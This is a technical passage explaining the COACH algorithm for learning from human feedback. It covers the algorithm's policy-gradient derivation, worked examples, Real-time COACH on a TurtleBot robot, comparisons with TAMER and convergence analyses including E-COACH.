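The two models differ most clearly on fading praise. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on. One is the study of Cobot, whose satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Another, *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), reports two experiments on what affects how often people give feedback, including whether they see themselves as teachers. Diminishing returns would explain the decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would too. Researchers cannot tell from a count of button presses whether a trainer is satisfied, is tired or has stopped caring about the lesson.

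The virtual-dog experiment largely avoids this problem because its result depends on whether feedback is positive or negative. A tired participant would leave the slider at zero, so fatigue cannot explain why one group tended towards praise and the others towards criticism. Participants had also done little work before the deciding step. The improving group had watched 6 steps, the degrading group 10 and the steady group 14.

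Ho and colleagues measured the strength of praise over a longer period. In the second of their 2015 experiments, 37 people taught one dog for eight "game days". Its route was again fixed in advance, and it improved until it was perfect on days 6 and 7. Praise for correct steps along the path declined but was still about 0.65 on the last day. In 2019 they extended the test with 41 new people and a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise fell by about 0.05 a day but was still about 0.43 on day 12, close to the point labelled "praise" on the slider.

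By then the advantage of a correct step should have been zero or very close to it. The participants almost certainly noticed how good the dog was, since their daily ratings of its ability in the 2015 experiment had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, according to the later article. How accurately they rated its improvement is less certain, because the average correlation for the same 37 people is 0.85 in the 2015 paper and 0.44 in the 2019 article. People can therefore judge an agent's current behaviour well enough to give something like the advantage, but the participants kept praising steps that had become routine. If praise had continued to fall at the same rate, it would have reached zero after about nine more days, so the results of a longer experiment might fit the advantage model better.

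Fatigue could also have caused some of this decline. A study could check this by letting a well-trained dog get worse and seeing whether strong feedback returns. Ho and colleagues did make the dog regress on day 13, but their analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12.

If praise fades because the agent has improved, it should fade faster for learners that master the route than for those that keep turning back. In their experiments with learning agents, Ho and colleagues found no detectable difference between the algorithms in how praise for these steps changed from day to day. That fits fatigue, or a habit of easing off, better than it fits advantage-based feedback. However, small differences in the overall level of praise fit advantage-based feedback better. In one experiment, people gave slightly more praise to the reward-maximising learners that planned ahead, which were especially hard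 to train. In another, they gave reward-maximising learners slightly more praise for correct steps close to the house, where these learners tended to turn back. An advantage-based trainer would do the same, because a correct step is a bigger improvement for an agent that usually gets it wrong.

Ho and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their right-or-wrong model did not fully explain the fading praise, and suggested adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. In the expanded model, a trainer would still praise a perfect dog's correct steps, but less than at the start, and would still criticise a dog that repeated a mistake. If those beliefs affected the feedback strongly enough, the trainer might also praise a wrong step that was better than the last one, as many people in the improving group did.

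## The COACH update

Each time the trainer gives feedback, COACH makes a small change to the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate (the size of the step), and f is the trainer's number. The last term has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that parameter increases. A positive f therefore makes the action more probable, and a negative f makes it less probable. The rule comes from a theorem about ordinary rewards, and its derivation determines what the trainer's number has to mean.

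### Deriving the update

Sutton and colleagues proved the policy gradient theorem, which gives the gradient of the policy's performance ρ:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. In each visited state, following this gradient shifts probability from actions with low Q to actions with high Q.

The proof shows that the gradient needs no term for how a new policy changes which states the agent visits. A change in the policy affects the value of a state directly, through the action probabilities there, and indirectly, through the values of the states that follow. Each indirect effect is a direct effect in some later state, so the total effect is a sum of direct effects over the states the agent visits. This is useful because an agent that doesn't know how its actions affect the environment could not calculate that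 term.

The theorem sums over all actions, but the agent only takes one at a time. Multiplying and dividing by π(s, a) solves this:

Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) = Σ_a π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is an average over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. If the agent draws each action from π and uses the bracket times Q as its update, its updates average to the gradient. The division compensates for the agent sampling some actions more often than others. By the chain rule, the bracket equals ∇ log π(s, a), so the update that MacGlashan and colleagues write with the division is the same as the one Arumugam and colleagues write with the logarithm.

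Now subtract from Q any quantity v(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. Its contribution to the gradient is

Σ_a ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) × ∇ Σ_a π(s, a) = v(s) × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 for all parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A quantity subtracted in this way, called a baseline, changes individual updates but not their average.

Putting f in the place of Q − v gives the COACH update, along with the condition that makes it valid:

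E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

E[f] is the average feedback the trainer would give for that action in that state under the agent's current policy. Individual signals can be wrong as long as the errors average to zero. Feedback equal to Q meets the condition with v = 0, and feedback equal to the advantage meets it with v = V.

Sutton and colleagues' proof that such steps lead to a local optimum also requires learning rates that shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. MacGlashan and colleagues used a fixed rate of 0.05 in their simulations, and Arumugam and colleagues used 0.00025, so the proof does not strictly cover either.

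### Why COACH needs no critic

The trainer supplies the advantage that a critic would otherwise help estimate, so a COACH agent does not need V, rewards or a discount factor.

Algorithms without a critic existed long before COACH. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s, replaces Q with the total reward that follows an action. This total is correct on average, but it also varies with chance events after the action. Sutton and colleagues note that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with a learned value function. COACH has the same simple form, but it uses feedback from a person, who can judge an action soon after it happens, without waiting for the outcome.

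*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this interpreting feedback as an advantage rather than a reward. It argues that the same interpretation suits other signals that depend on the learner's current competence, including most forms of intrinsic motivation (rewards an agent generates for itself, such as a reward for finding something new).

The disadvantage is that a COACH agent has nothing to check the trainer's feedback against. If the trainer keeps misjudging an action, the agent will learn the mistake, whereas later rewards can correct a critic's bad estimates.

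### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with Q values of 0, 1 and 3, and that these values stay fixed while it learns. At first it takes the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so V = 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.2. Later it takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so V = 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 3 = 2.75.

| Action | Q | Advantage early | Advantage later |
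|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.2 | −2.75 |
| Middle | 1 | +0.8 | −1.75 |
| Best | 3 | +2.8 | +0.25 |

The agent has a softmax policy whose parameters are preference scores, one for each action. An action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. In ∇ log π, the entry for the action just taken is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for each other action is minus that action's probability.

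Early in training, the agent happens to take the middle action, and the trainer gives its advantage, 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, α × f is 0.4, and the scores change as follows:

- worst: −0.4 × 0.90 = −0.36
- middle: +0.4 × 0.95 = +0.38
- best: −0.4 × 0.05 = −0.02

The middle action's probability rises from 5% to 9.7%, and the worst action's falls from 90% to 83.7%. The best action's probability also rises, from 5% to 6.5%, even though its score fell slightly, because the worst action's score fell much more. Praising a mediocre action can therefore make a better one more likely.

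If the agent takes the middle action under the later policy, the trainer gives feedback of −1.75, and one update cuts that action's probability from 5% to 1.1%. With the middle action's probability held at 5%, its advantage turns negative once the best action's probability passes about 32%.

These are single updates. For a softmax policy, the average change in an action's score is α × π × advantage. Early in training, this is −0.09 for the worst action, +0.02 for the middle one and +0.07 for the best. A trainer who gave the raw Q values of 0, 1 and 3 as feedback would produce the same averages, but individual updates would differ because the worst action would get 0 and cause no change.

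### What the condition asks of a trainer

Because v(s) can be any function of the state, a trainer can give higher feedback whenever the robot is near the ball and lower feedback everywhere else. This doesn't change the average update as long as the trainer shifts the feedback for good and bad moves in the same state by the same amount.

The Q in the condition is harder to get right, because it depends on what the agent will do next. In the earlier robot-and-ball example, the detour behind the chair was worth 8.1 because the robot always came back from there. If it went out of the door half the time, the detour would be worth 4.05. The trainer has to judge the detour by what this robot will probably do afterwards, which may differ from what a competent robot would do.

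Trainers can only estimate an action's probability by watching the agent, which is slow for rare actions. If the agent takes an action 5% of the time in a state, there is a 36% chance that the trainer won't see it in 20 visits. The policy also changes during training. In the worked example, one signal nearly doubled an action's probability, so an estimate based on the last 20 visits could already be out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

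The trainer also has to foresee long-term consequences. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that this is too much to ask. They write that if an agent treats feedback as a value to maximise, a non-expert would have to track the whole sequence of future rewards and estimate their sum. They prefer to treat feedback as a judgement of the chosen action, which doesn't require that estimate.

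Taken literally, COACH's condition is open to the same objection, since Q is a sum of future rewards. But only the differences between actions matter, so the trainer can compare two moves, which is often much easier than valuing either one. It is easy to see that turning towards the ball is better than turning away from it, though harder to judge whether turning towards it is three times as much of an improvement as rolling forward.

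The overall scale of the trainer's feedback matters less, because doubling every number has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. But if the trainer doubles the numbers only in some states, the agent gives those states too much weight, and the average update no longer follows the gradient of performance. This matters most when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, because an update that improves behaviour in one state can worsen it in another.

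### Feedback limited to +1, 0 and −1

Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the three-valued f in Deep COACH only guides the direction of the update. If the trainer in the worked example gives the sign of each advantage, then early in training the worst action gets −1 and the other two get +1. The average changes in score for the worst, middle and best actions are −0.09, +0.045 and +0.045, compared with −0.09, +0.02 and +0.07 for exact advantages. The update therefore no longer raises the best action's score more than the middle one's.

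This can correct itself if the trainer's standards rise. If the middle and best actions become more common at the same rate, V passes 1 once each has a probability of 25%. After that, the middle action gets −1 and only the best action gets praise. A trainer who never raised their standards would keep praising both, so the feedback would not favor the better one.

Differences between mistakes also disappear. In the example of the robot and the ball, leaving through the door eventually had an advantage of −8.91, and taking the detour had an advantage of −0.81. Both now get −1, although the first mistake is eleven times as large.

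A trainer could convey the size of an advantage by how often they give feedback, because the condition applies only to average feedback. Early in the worked example, they could criticise the worst action 7% of the time, praise the middle one 27% of the time and praise the best one 93% of the time. The average feedback would then be one third of each advantage, so the average update would be the same as with exact advantages and one third of the learning rate. Trainers wouldn't do this deliberately, but one who reacts more reliably to big improvements than to small ones does something similar.

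### Praise for every action

A trainer who gives +1 for everything acts only as a baseline, so the average update is zero. Under the early policy, praise for the worst action raises its score by only 0.05, because its probability is already 90%. Praise for either of the other actions raises that action's score by 0.475 and lowers the worst action's by 0.45. The worst action's score rises 90% of the time and falls 10% of the time, so the changes cancel exactly on average.

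But an agent learns from one signal at a time. If all three actions start out equally likely, the first +1 raises the probability of whichever action the agent took from 33% to 45%. The policy then drifts at random, and the trainer may think the agent is learning.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a related problem, in which all the signals are positive but the better action gets a larger one. Their agent chose between two options worth 1 and 0, and they used a baseline of −1, so the signals were 2 and 1. Depending on the learning rate, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse option. Each time the agent chose that option, it became more likely to choose it again, which Chung and colleagues call "committal" behaviour. In a second problem, with three options, some runs with a low baseline settled on the second-best option, but all runs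 with V as the baseline reached the best one.

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update and can take very large steps when an action is rare. COACH uses the ordinary gradient. Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result for it, but saw similar committal behaviour in their experiments. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using V as a baseline can ensure that the natural gradient converges to a globally optimal policy, and follows up on earlier suggestions that reducing committal behaviour matters more than reducing noise. A trainer who gives true advantages supplies this baseline automatically, but people tend to praise almost everything, which does not supply it.

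The cancellation also depends on two details that the COACH experiments changed. The first is the form of the update. On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the chosen action's score directly and leaves out the term that lowers the others, in order to communicate preferences to the robot faster. With exact advantages, both versions have the same average update, because advantages average to zero under the policy. If every action gets +1, the variant raises the scores by 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025 on average, which strengthens whatever the agent already does most.

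The second is how the agent chooses its actions. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, to make its behaviour easier for the trainer to follow. In a given state, uniform praise then always goes to the same action, and is never offset by praise for rarer ones. A trainer who watches an agent always do the same thing in a state would also conclude that this is its average behaviour there, which gives the action an advantage of zero. If trainers' feedback matched the advantage of what they saw, they would never give a Deep COACH agent any feedback. Their praise and criticism must therefore be relative to something else, such as the target policy.

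### What silence means

When the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0, so the update is zero and the policy doesn't change. A satisfied trainer can therefore stop pressing buttons without undoing what the agent has learned. Pilarski's prosthetic arm used a critic, so the same silence could count as less reward than the critic had predicted.

Selective silence does affect learning over many steps. Suppose one trainer gives +1 for the middle and best actions and says nothing about the worst, while another gives −1 for the worst and says nothing about the others. Their feedback differs by exactly 1 for every action. This constant difference acts as a baseline, so the average updates are identical, and both make the worst action less likely. Under the early policy, however, the first trainer gives feedback on 10% of steps and causes large changes, while the second gives feedback on 90% of steps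 and causes small ones.

Unlike SABL, COACH doesn't need to infer what type of trainer it has before interpreting a silence, but it learns nothing from the silence at the moment it occurs.

Even willing trainers are often silent. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people judge recorded games of Pac-Man, and the judges were silent about 30% of the time on average. The researchers later told half of them that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They gave the judgements to an agent that used Policy Shaping and also learned from the game's score. On one board, the agent averaged 371 points with data from the first group, 410 with data from the second, and 413 with data from people who had no instructions about silence. So what people believe about silence can affect how useful their feedback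 is, at least for that algorithm.

In TAMER, by contrast, an action with a predicted score of 0 ranks above one that the trainer has criticised and below one that the trainer has praised. If TAMER treated each silence as feedback of 0, ten silences with a step size of 0.2 would reduce a score of 0.8 to below 0.1. Knox and Stone avoid this by skipping the update when there is no feedback, so TAMER and COACH both keep what they have learned when the trainer stops responding.

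TAMER and COACH differ when the trainer gives weak praise. TAMER compares each signal with its prediction, while COACH compares it with zero. MacGlashan and colleagues showed why this matters by training a TurtleBot with TAMER. They taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the score for staying still fell below the score for moving forward. The replay buffer that Warnell and colleagues added in Deep TAMER might reduce this problem, because the agent would keep training on the earlier, stronger praise. But it would also keep training on old praise for actions that the trainer has since begun to criticise.

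In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action it applies to. This prevents that kind of unlearning, but also stops a trainer from expressing disappointment by praising less. If they give +1 where they used to give +4, the action still becomes more likely, but more slowly. To make it less likely, they have to criticise it or praise something else.

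## Real-time COACH on a robot

The basic COACH update pairs each signal with one action. This suits an agent that acts slowly, but the TurtleBot chose about 30 actions a second. Knox and Stone had already concluded that a trainer cannot label individual actions even when the agent takes only several per second. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed Real-time COACH, which applies each signal to a stretch of recent behaviour.

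### The algorithm step by step

The programmer first chooses a learning rate α, a delay d and one or more decay rates λ between 0 and 1. For each decay rate, the robot keeps an eligibility trace, e_λ, which is a fading record of its recent actions. Every trace starts at zero. The robot then repeats four steps, in this case every 33 milliseconds:

1. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
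2. It observes the new state, adds up any feedback that has just arrived to get f, and notes which trace the trainer has selected.
3. It looks up the state and action from d steps ago and updates every trace: new e_λ = λ × e_λ + ∇ log π(s, a).
4. It changes the policy using the selected trace: change in θ = α × f × e_λ.

As in the basic update, ∇ log π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that makes an action more probable. A trace adds up these changes for all the actions the robot took at least d steps ago. The action from d steps ago has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. When f is 0, the policy stays the same, but the algorithm still updates the traces. If d and λ are both 0, the algorithm reduces to the basic update.

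A trace has only one number for each parameter, however long the session lasts, so the robot never has to store its whole history. (Deep COACH gives up this economy and stores windows of past experience.)

### Allowing for reaction time

MacGlashan and colleagues say that a trainer's feedback usually comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, or 6 to 24 of the robot's steps. They set the delay d to 6 steps, which is 0.198 seconds. If the trainer presses +1 during step 100, the action at step 94 gets full credit, earlier actions get less, and the actions at steps 95 to 100 get none.

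A delay of 6 steps assumes a very fast trainer, but it is safer than an average value because a trace only credits actions taken at least d steps before the press. If d were 15 steps, or about half a second, a press 0.3 seconds after an action would give that action no credit. With d at 6, a press 0.8 seconds after an action still credits it, with a weight of 0.95^18, or about 0.40, on the shorter of the robot's two traces.

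The disadvantage is that the 18 actions after it get more credit, although the trainer was not reacting to them. This does little harm if the robot is still doing the same thing, but can reward the wrong action if the robot has just changed direction. Arumugam and colleagues note that the right delay depends on both the trainer and the task.

### How far back a signal reaches

The TurtleBot had two traces, and the trainer selected one by choosing a button. The +1 and −1 buttons used a decay rate of 0.95, and the +4 button used 0.9999. The two rates look similar, but they have very different effects at 30 steps a second:

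| Time before the most recent credited action | Weight with λ = 0.95 | Weight with λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 seconds | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 2 seconds | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 30 seconds | practically 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 minutes | practically 0 | 0.70 |

With a rate of 0.95, credit halves in about 14 steps, or 0.45 seconds, so +1 and −1 apply mainly to the last second or so. With 0.9999, credit halves in about 6,900 steps, or nearly four minutes. The trainer taught each behaviour in less than two minutes, so a +4 applied to almost everything the robot had done in the session.

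A +4 is therefore much stronger than four presses of +1. The weights in the shorter trace add up to at most 20, while those in the longer trace add up to about 3,050 after two minutes, or about 12,200 when multiplied by 4. By this measure, a +4 at the end of a two-minute session assigns about 600 times as much credit as a +1. Its actual effect on the policy depends on the learning rate, which the paper does not give for the robot.

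Each button set both the size of the feedback and how far back it applied, so the trainer could not criticise a whole session or strongly praise the last second with a single press. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that an interface could let the trainer choose the trace separately.

The trainer can strongly praise brief behavior by pressing +1 several times, because the algorithm adds up feedback, an idea taken from TAMER. The robot's steps are shorter than the time between even fast presses, so each press normally falls in a different step and causes its own update. If the trainer presses three times, 0.2 seconds apart, an action that gets full credit from the first press gets 0.74 from the second and 0.54 from the third, or 2.28 in total. The rest of the extra credit goes to other actions, including some that came later.

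Traces also bring back part of the reward interpretation that COACH was meant to avoid. Each action receives credit from every signal that follows it, shrinking by a factor of λ per step. A reward-maximising algorithm adds up later rewards in the same way, with λ as the discount factor. If the robot backs away from the ball and a second later earns +1 for rolling towards it, the retreat gets about 0.21 of the credit. A −1 for the retreat would more than cancel this. But a +4 for the approach would give the retreat almost as much credit as a +1 gives the approach, so a trainer who used +4 often could encourage the robot to go back and forth.

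### What the robot could see

The TurtleBot carried a Kinect, a sensor that records both colour and depth, but MacGlashan and colleagues used only the colour images. They converted each image into features in four stages:

1. Two filters picked out the colours of the ball and the cylinder, producing a separate image for each.
2. The program divided each of these images into an 8 × 8 grid and added up the colour in each square.
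3. It passed each total x through three functions of the form min(x/φ, 1), each with a different value of φ.
4. It slid a 2 × 8 window across each resulting grid, one square at a time, and kept the largest value in each position.

The third stage lets the robot judge distance, because a closer object fills more of the image. Suppose a square contains 40 units of pink when the ball is far and 400 when it is near. With φ = 10, the function gives 1 in both cases, but with φ = 200, it gives 0.2 for the far ball and 1 for the near one.

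If the window in the last stage spans the full height of the grid and stays inside it, the window has seven positions. With two colours and three values of φ, this gives 42 features, which roughly describe each object's horizontal position and distance.

With these features, the trainer only had to teach the robot which of five actions to take when, for instance, there was a lot of pink straight ahead, not what a ball looks like or how to tell near from far. This is probably much of the reason training was fast. MacGlashan and colleagues left learning the features to future work.

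The robot scored each action with a weighted sum of the features plus a default preference, which determined its behavior when neither object was in view. A softmax turned these scores into probabilities. The published algorithm then draws an action at random according to these probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues write that COACH takes the most probable action. With random draws, a robot with similar probabilities for turning left and turning right would switch between the two many times a second, so its trainer would find its behavior harder to interpret.

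The trainer could not see the features either, and not knowing what the robot perceived had already caused problems for trainers of another robot. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a robot called Nexi to move in relation to an object that the trainer carried. A motion-capture system tracked the object, but when the object left the cameras' range, Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position. The trainer, unaware of this, gave feedback on a situation that the robot had not perceived. This was the most common reason for failed sessions until the researchers added an alarm.

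Nexi also took time to start moving after a change of action, so feedback could go to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer could see and judge it. Real-time COACH keeps the actions short and relies on the traces to spread credit over recent actions.

### Teaching the five behaviours

The trainer taught the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, using the same settings for all five, and also tried to teach them with TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues call training "flat" when the trainer teaches a behaviour directly and "compositional" when the trainer builds it from simpler ones.

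| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Training | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | Flat | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Turn away from the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | Flat | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Flat | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Compositional | Learned | Failed |
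| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Compositional | Learned | Failed |

In every case, the trainer matched the strength of the feedback to the size of the improvement and gave less praise as the robot settled into a behaviour. With COACH, the trainer could watch the robot and correct only what it still did wrong, without stopping training to test it.

To teach the robot to alternate between a ball and a cylinder, the trainer began with the ball alone and taught the robot to approach it and turn away once near. The trainer then did the same with the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot moved back and forth between them, although the trainer had never taught that sequence.

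The policy responds only to the current image, so the robot has no memory of which object it visited last. It can still alternate between the ball and the cylinder because turning away from one eventually brings the other into view, and the robot has already learned to approach both. The two objects also have separate colour features, so training on one need not disrupt what the robot has learned about the other.

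For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a method in which an animal first learns to follow an object and the trainer then uses that object to lead it through a more complex behaviour. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4. This reinforced turning to face the cylinder, moving towards it and stopping on arrival. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

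The linear policy suggests how this worked. While the robot followed the ball towards the cylinder, both objects were often in view. The +4 feedback strengthened the link between each action and everything then in view, including the cylinder. "Forward" therefore gained weight on the cylinder's features, which were later enough to produce the action without the ball.

The +4 also credited the robot's actions from before it learned to follow the ball. If the robot had tried all five actions about equally often in similar views, their scores would rise by similar amounts, which would make little difference. But the +4 would reinforce any mistake the robot had made consistently during that time.

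Lure training probably also depended on the robot's variant of the update, which leaves out the term that lowers the other actions' scores. Under the derived rule, praise for a long stretch of the robot's usual behaviour cancels out on average, so a +4 at the end would do little to associate that behaviour with the cylinder. The variant does create the association, because it strengthens whatever the robot did most. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report trying the derived rule on the robot, so their success with the lure is evidence for the variant, to which the convergence argument does not directly apply.

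### Where TAMER failed

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER because TAMER was the only other algorithm they knew of that had learned successfully from human feedback on a similar robot, citing the work with Nexi. They gave TAMER the same features as COACH. TAMER spread each feedback signal evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

TAMER learned the three flat behaviours but tended to forget them. After teaching a new response, the trainer often had to repeat feedback for an old one. The forgetting ruined the alternating behaviour. Once the robot had learned how to respond to the cylinder, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course on its way to the ball.

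MacGlashan and colleagues believe that the cause was TAMER's habit of treating each signal as a target for its predictions. They constructed the test described earlier, in which a single reward for staying still made the robot move forward, to show how this can happen. A simplified calculation reproduces the result. Suppose there are only two features, one equal to 1 when the ball is visible and the other equal to 1 when the cylinder is visible. Training has produced these scores:

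- With the ball alone, many rapid rewards have given "stay" a score of 4.
- With the cylinder alone, "forward" has a score of 3.

When both objects are visible, "stay" still scores 4 and "forward" scores 3, so the robot correctly stays. The trainer gives a single +1. TAMER had predicted 4, so the error is 1 − 4 = −3. With a step size of 0.2, TAMER subtracts 0.6 from each of the two weights for "stay". The score for "stay" falls to 2.8, below the 3 for "forward", so the robot moves forward.

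MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER consistently unlearned the action in this test. This does not prove the same thing caused the forgetting in the alternating task, since they do not report how the predicted scores changed during those sessions. Their trainer also deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, and a trainer who kept praise constant might have had less trouble with TAMER.

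TAMER failed with the lure because it could credit only 0.6 seconds of behaviour, so a reward at the cylinder could not be credited to the turn and approach that led there. MacGlashan and colleagues expected it to fail for this reason. COACH with only its shorter trace would probably have failed too, because that trace gives an action two seconds before a +1 only 4% of full credit. This part of the comparison therefore shows the value of a long trace, but provides little evidence about whether feedback resembles an advantage.

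The study does not show that COACH learns faster than TAMER either. Knox and colleagues needed 4.7 to 27.3 minutes of active training for each of Nexi's five behaviours, compared with less than two minutes on the TurtleBot. But Nexi's actions lasted so long that it made fewer than 200 decisions in 4.7 minutes, while the TurtleBot made about 3,600 in two minutes. MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how long TAMER took to learn the three flat behaviours on the TurtleBot.

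The COACH paper describes its robot results as qualitative and supports them with a video. It does not report how many times each behaviour was tried, how often training failed or how many signals the trainer gave. The only trainer was a co-author, who knew which strategies COACH could use and which ones TAMER could not. A comparison with several trainers who did not know which algorithm they were using would show whether COACH's advantage on the composed behaviours depends on that knowledge.

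## Which kinds of feedback COACH converges under

COACH follows the policy gradient if the trainer's average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus a quantity that depends only on the state. People may follow some other rule, and the designer of an agent cannot know beforehand which one. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore analysed COACH under three models of the trainer:

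- Reward feedback is the task's immediate reward: f = R(s, a).
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 if it does not.
- Advantage feedback is the action's advantage under the agent's current policy: f = A(s, a).

In the earlier example of the robot far from a ball, reward feedback is 0 whether the robot goes forward, takes the detour or leaves, because only reaching the ball earns a reward. Policy feedback is 1 for going forward and 0 for the other two actions. Advantage feedback for the detour changes from positive to negative as the robot improves.

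In general, only advantage feedback meets COACH's condition. A reward is just the first term of Q, and a label of 1 or 0 leaves out how much the action matters.

### A comparison with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues had already compared three similar kinds of feedback, using a program as the trainer. In a grid of eight squares by five, the agent had to get from one end of a row to the other while avoiding the six squares in between. "Task" feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering one of those six squares and 0 otherwise, which makes it reward feedback. "Action" feedback also gave +1 for each action that matched an optimal policy, so it was close to policy feedback. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage, which the program calculated from the learner's current policy.

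They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times, ended any episode that reached 1,000 steps, and reported the median number of steps to the goal.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Poor | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor for about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

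Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. COACH failed on task feedback because λ was set to 0, which applies each signal to only one action. The +5 at the goal strengthens only the last move, so the agent learns no preference among directions when it is far from both the goal and the forbidden squares. The shortest safe route takes nine moves. With λ = 0.9, the first move gets 0.9^8, or about 43%, as much credit for reaching the goal as the last.

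MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several kinds of feedback, but they changed the trace to λ = 0.9 to get a reasonable result on task feedback. They do not report how that setting performed on the other two kinds. On action feedback, the margin between success and failure might have been small, because stepping away from the goal and back forever would earn credit of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.7, compared with 5 for finishing.

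A low step count does not show that the agent learned to avoid the forbidden squares, because walking straight through them takes seven steps and the safe route takes nine.

TAMER's results need more caution because the paper prints an unusual version of the algorithm. The printed rule adds α × f to the predicted score, whereas standard TAMER adds α × (f − prediction). Suppose the detour gets +6.39 three times early in training and −0.81 each time after that, with a step size of 0.2. The detour's score then takes 24 criticisms to turn negative under the additive rule, compared with 8 under the standard rule. If MacGlashan and colleagues ran the rule as printed, it may have caused part of the 29% failure rate. The additive rule also could not have produced the forgetting they saw on the TurtleBot, because a positive signal never lowers a score under that rule.

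Exact advantage feedback causes another problem for TAMER and Q-learning, whichever rule they use, because an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero. TAMER took a random action 20% of the time in this experiment, and without these actions it would have had little to learn from. COACH samples its actions from its policy, so it keeps trying alternatives and getting informative feedback.

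### The missing discount factor

Shah and colleagues object that COACH does not account for the discount factor γ. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of five states in a row. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Going left is therefore worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. They argue that COACH with reward feedback behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when going right is better.

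That depends on the trace. Write f_t for the feedback on the action at step t. When COACH uses a trace, each action collects credit from its own feedback and from everything that follows:

f_t + λf_{t+1} + λ²f_{t+2} + …

In the five-state example, going left collects 4 + 10λ. If λ is 1, the total is 14, and COACH does wrongly go left when γ is low. But a programmer who knows that γ is 0.3 can set λ to 0.3. Going left then collects 7 and going right collects 10, so COACH learns to go right. The example shows that λ can be badly chosen, which is a smaller fault than the one Shah and colleagues describe.

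Their deeper point is that COACH omits a second use of γ. The policy gradient theorem weights a visit to a state at step t by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 an update at step 10 should count about a third as much as one at step 0. COACH weights them equally, whatever the value of λ. MacGlashan and colleagues did state that their argument holds if the agent visits states according to the discounted distribution, but an agent that simply runs in its environment does not visit them that way.

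### E-COACH

To supply the missing weight, Shah and colleagues propose Episodic COACH, or E-COACH. At the start of each episode, the agent sets the trace e and the step count t to zero. It then repeats three steps:

1. It draws an action from its policy and receives feedback f.
2. It adds the action to the trace without any fading: new e = e + ∇ log π(s, a).
3. It changes the policy: change in θ = α × γ^t × f × e, and adds 1 to t.

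Here the credit for the action at step t comes to

γ^t × (f_t + γf_{t+1} + γ²f_{t+2} + …)

If f is the reward, the part in brackets averages to Q(s, a), and the factor in front is the weight that the theorem requires. E-COACH therefore has the same average update as REINFORCE, the older algorithm that waits for the total reward. This is the core of Shah and colleagues' first theorem, which covers reward feedback. Their theorem assumes that the policy is fixed during an episode, but the algorithm changes the policy at every step, so the result is a good approximation only when the learning rate is small.

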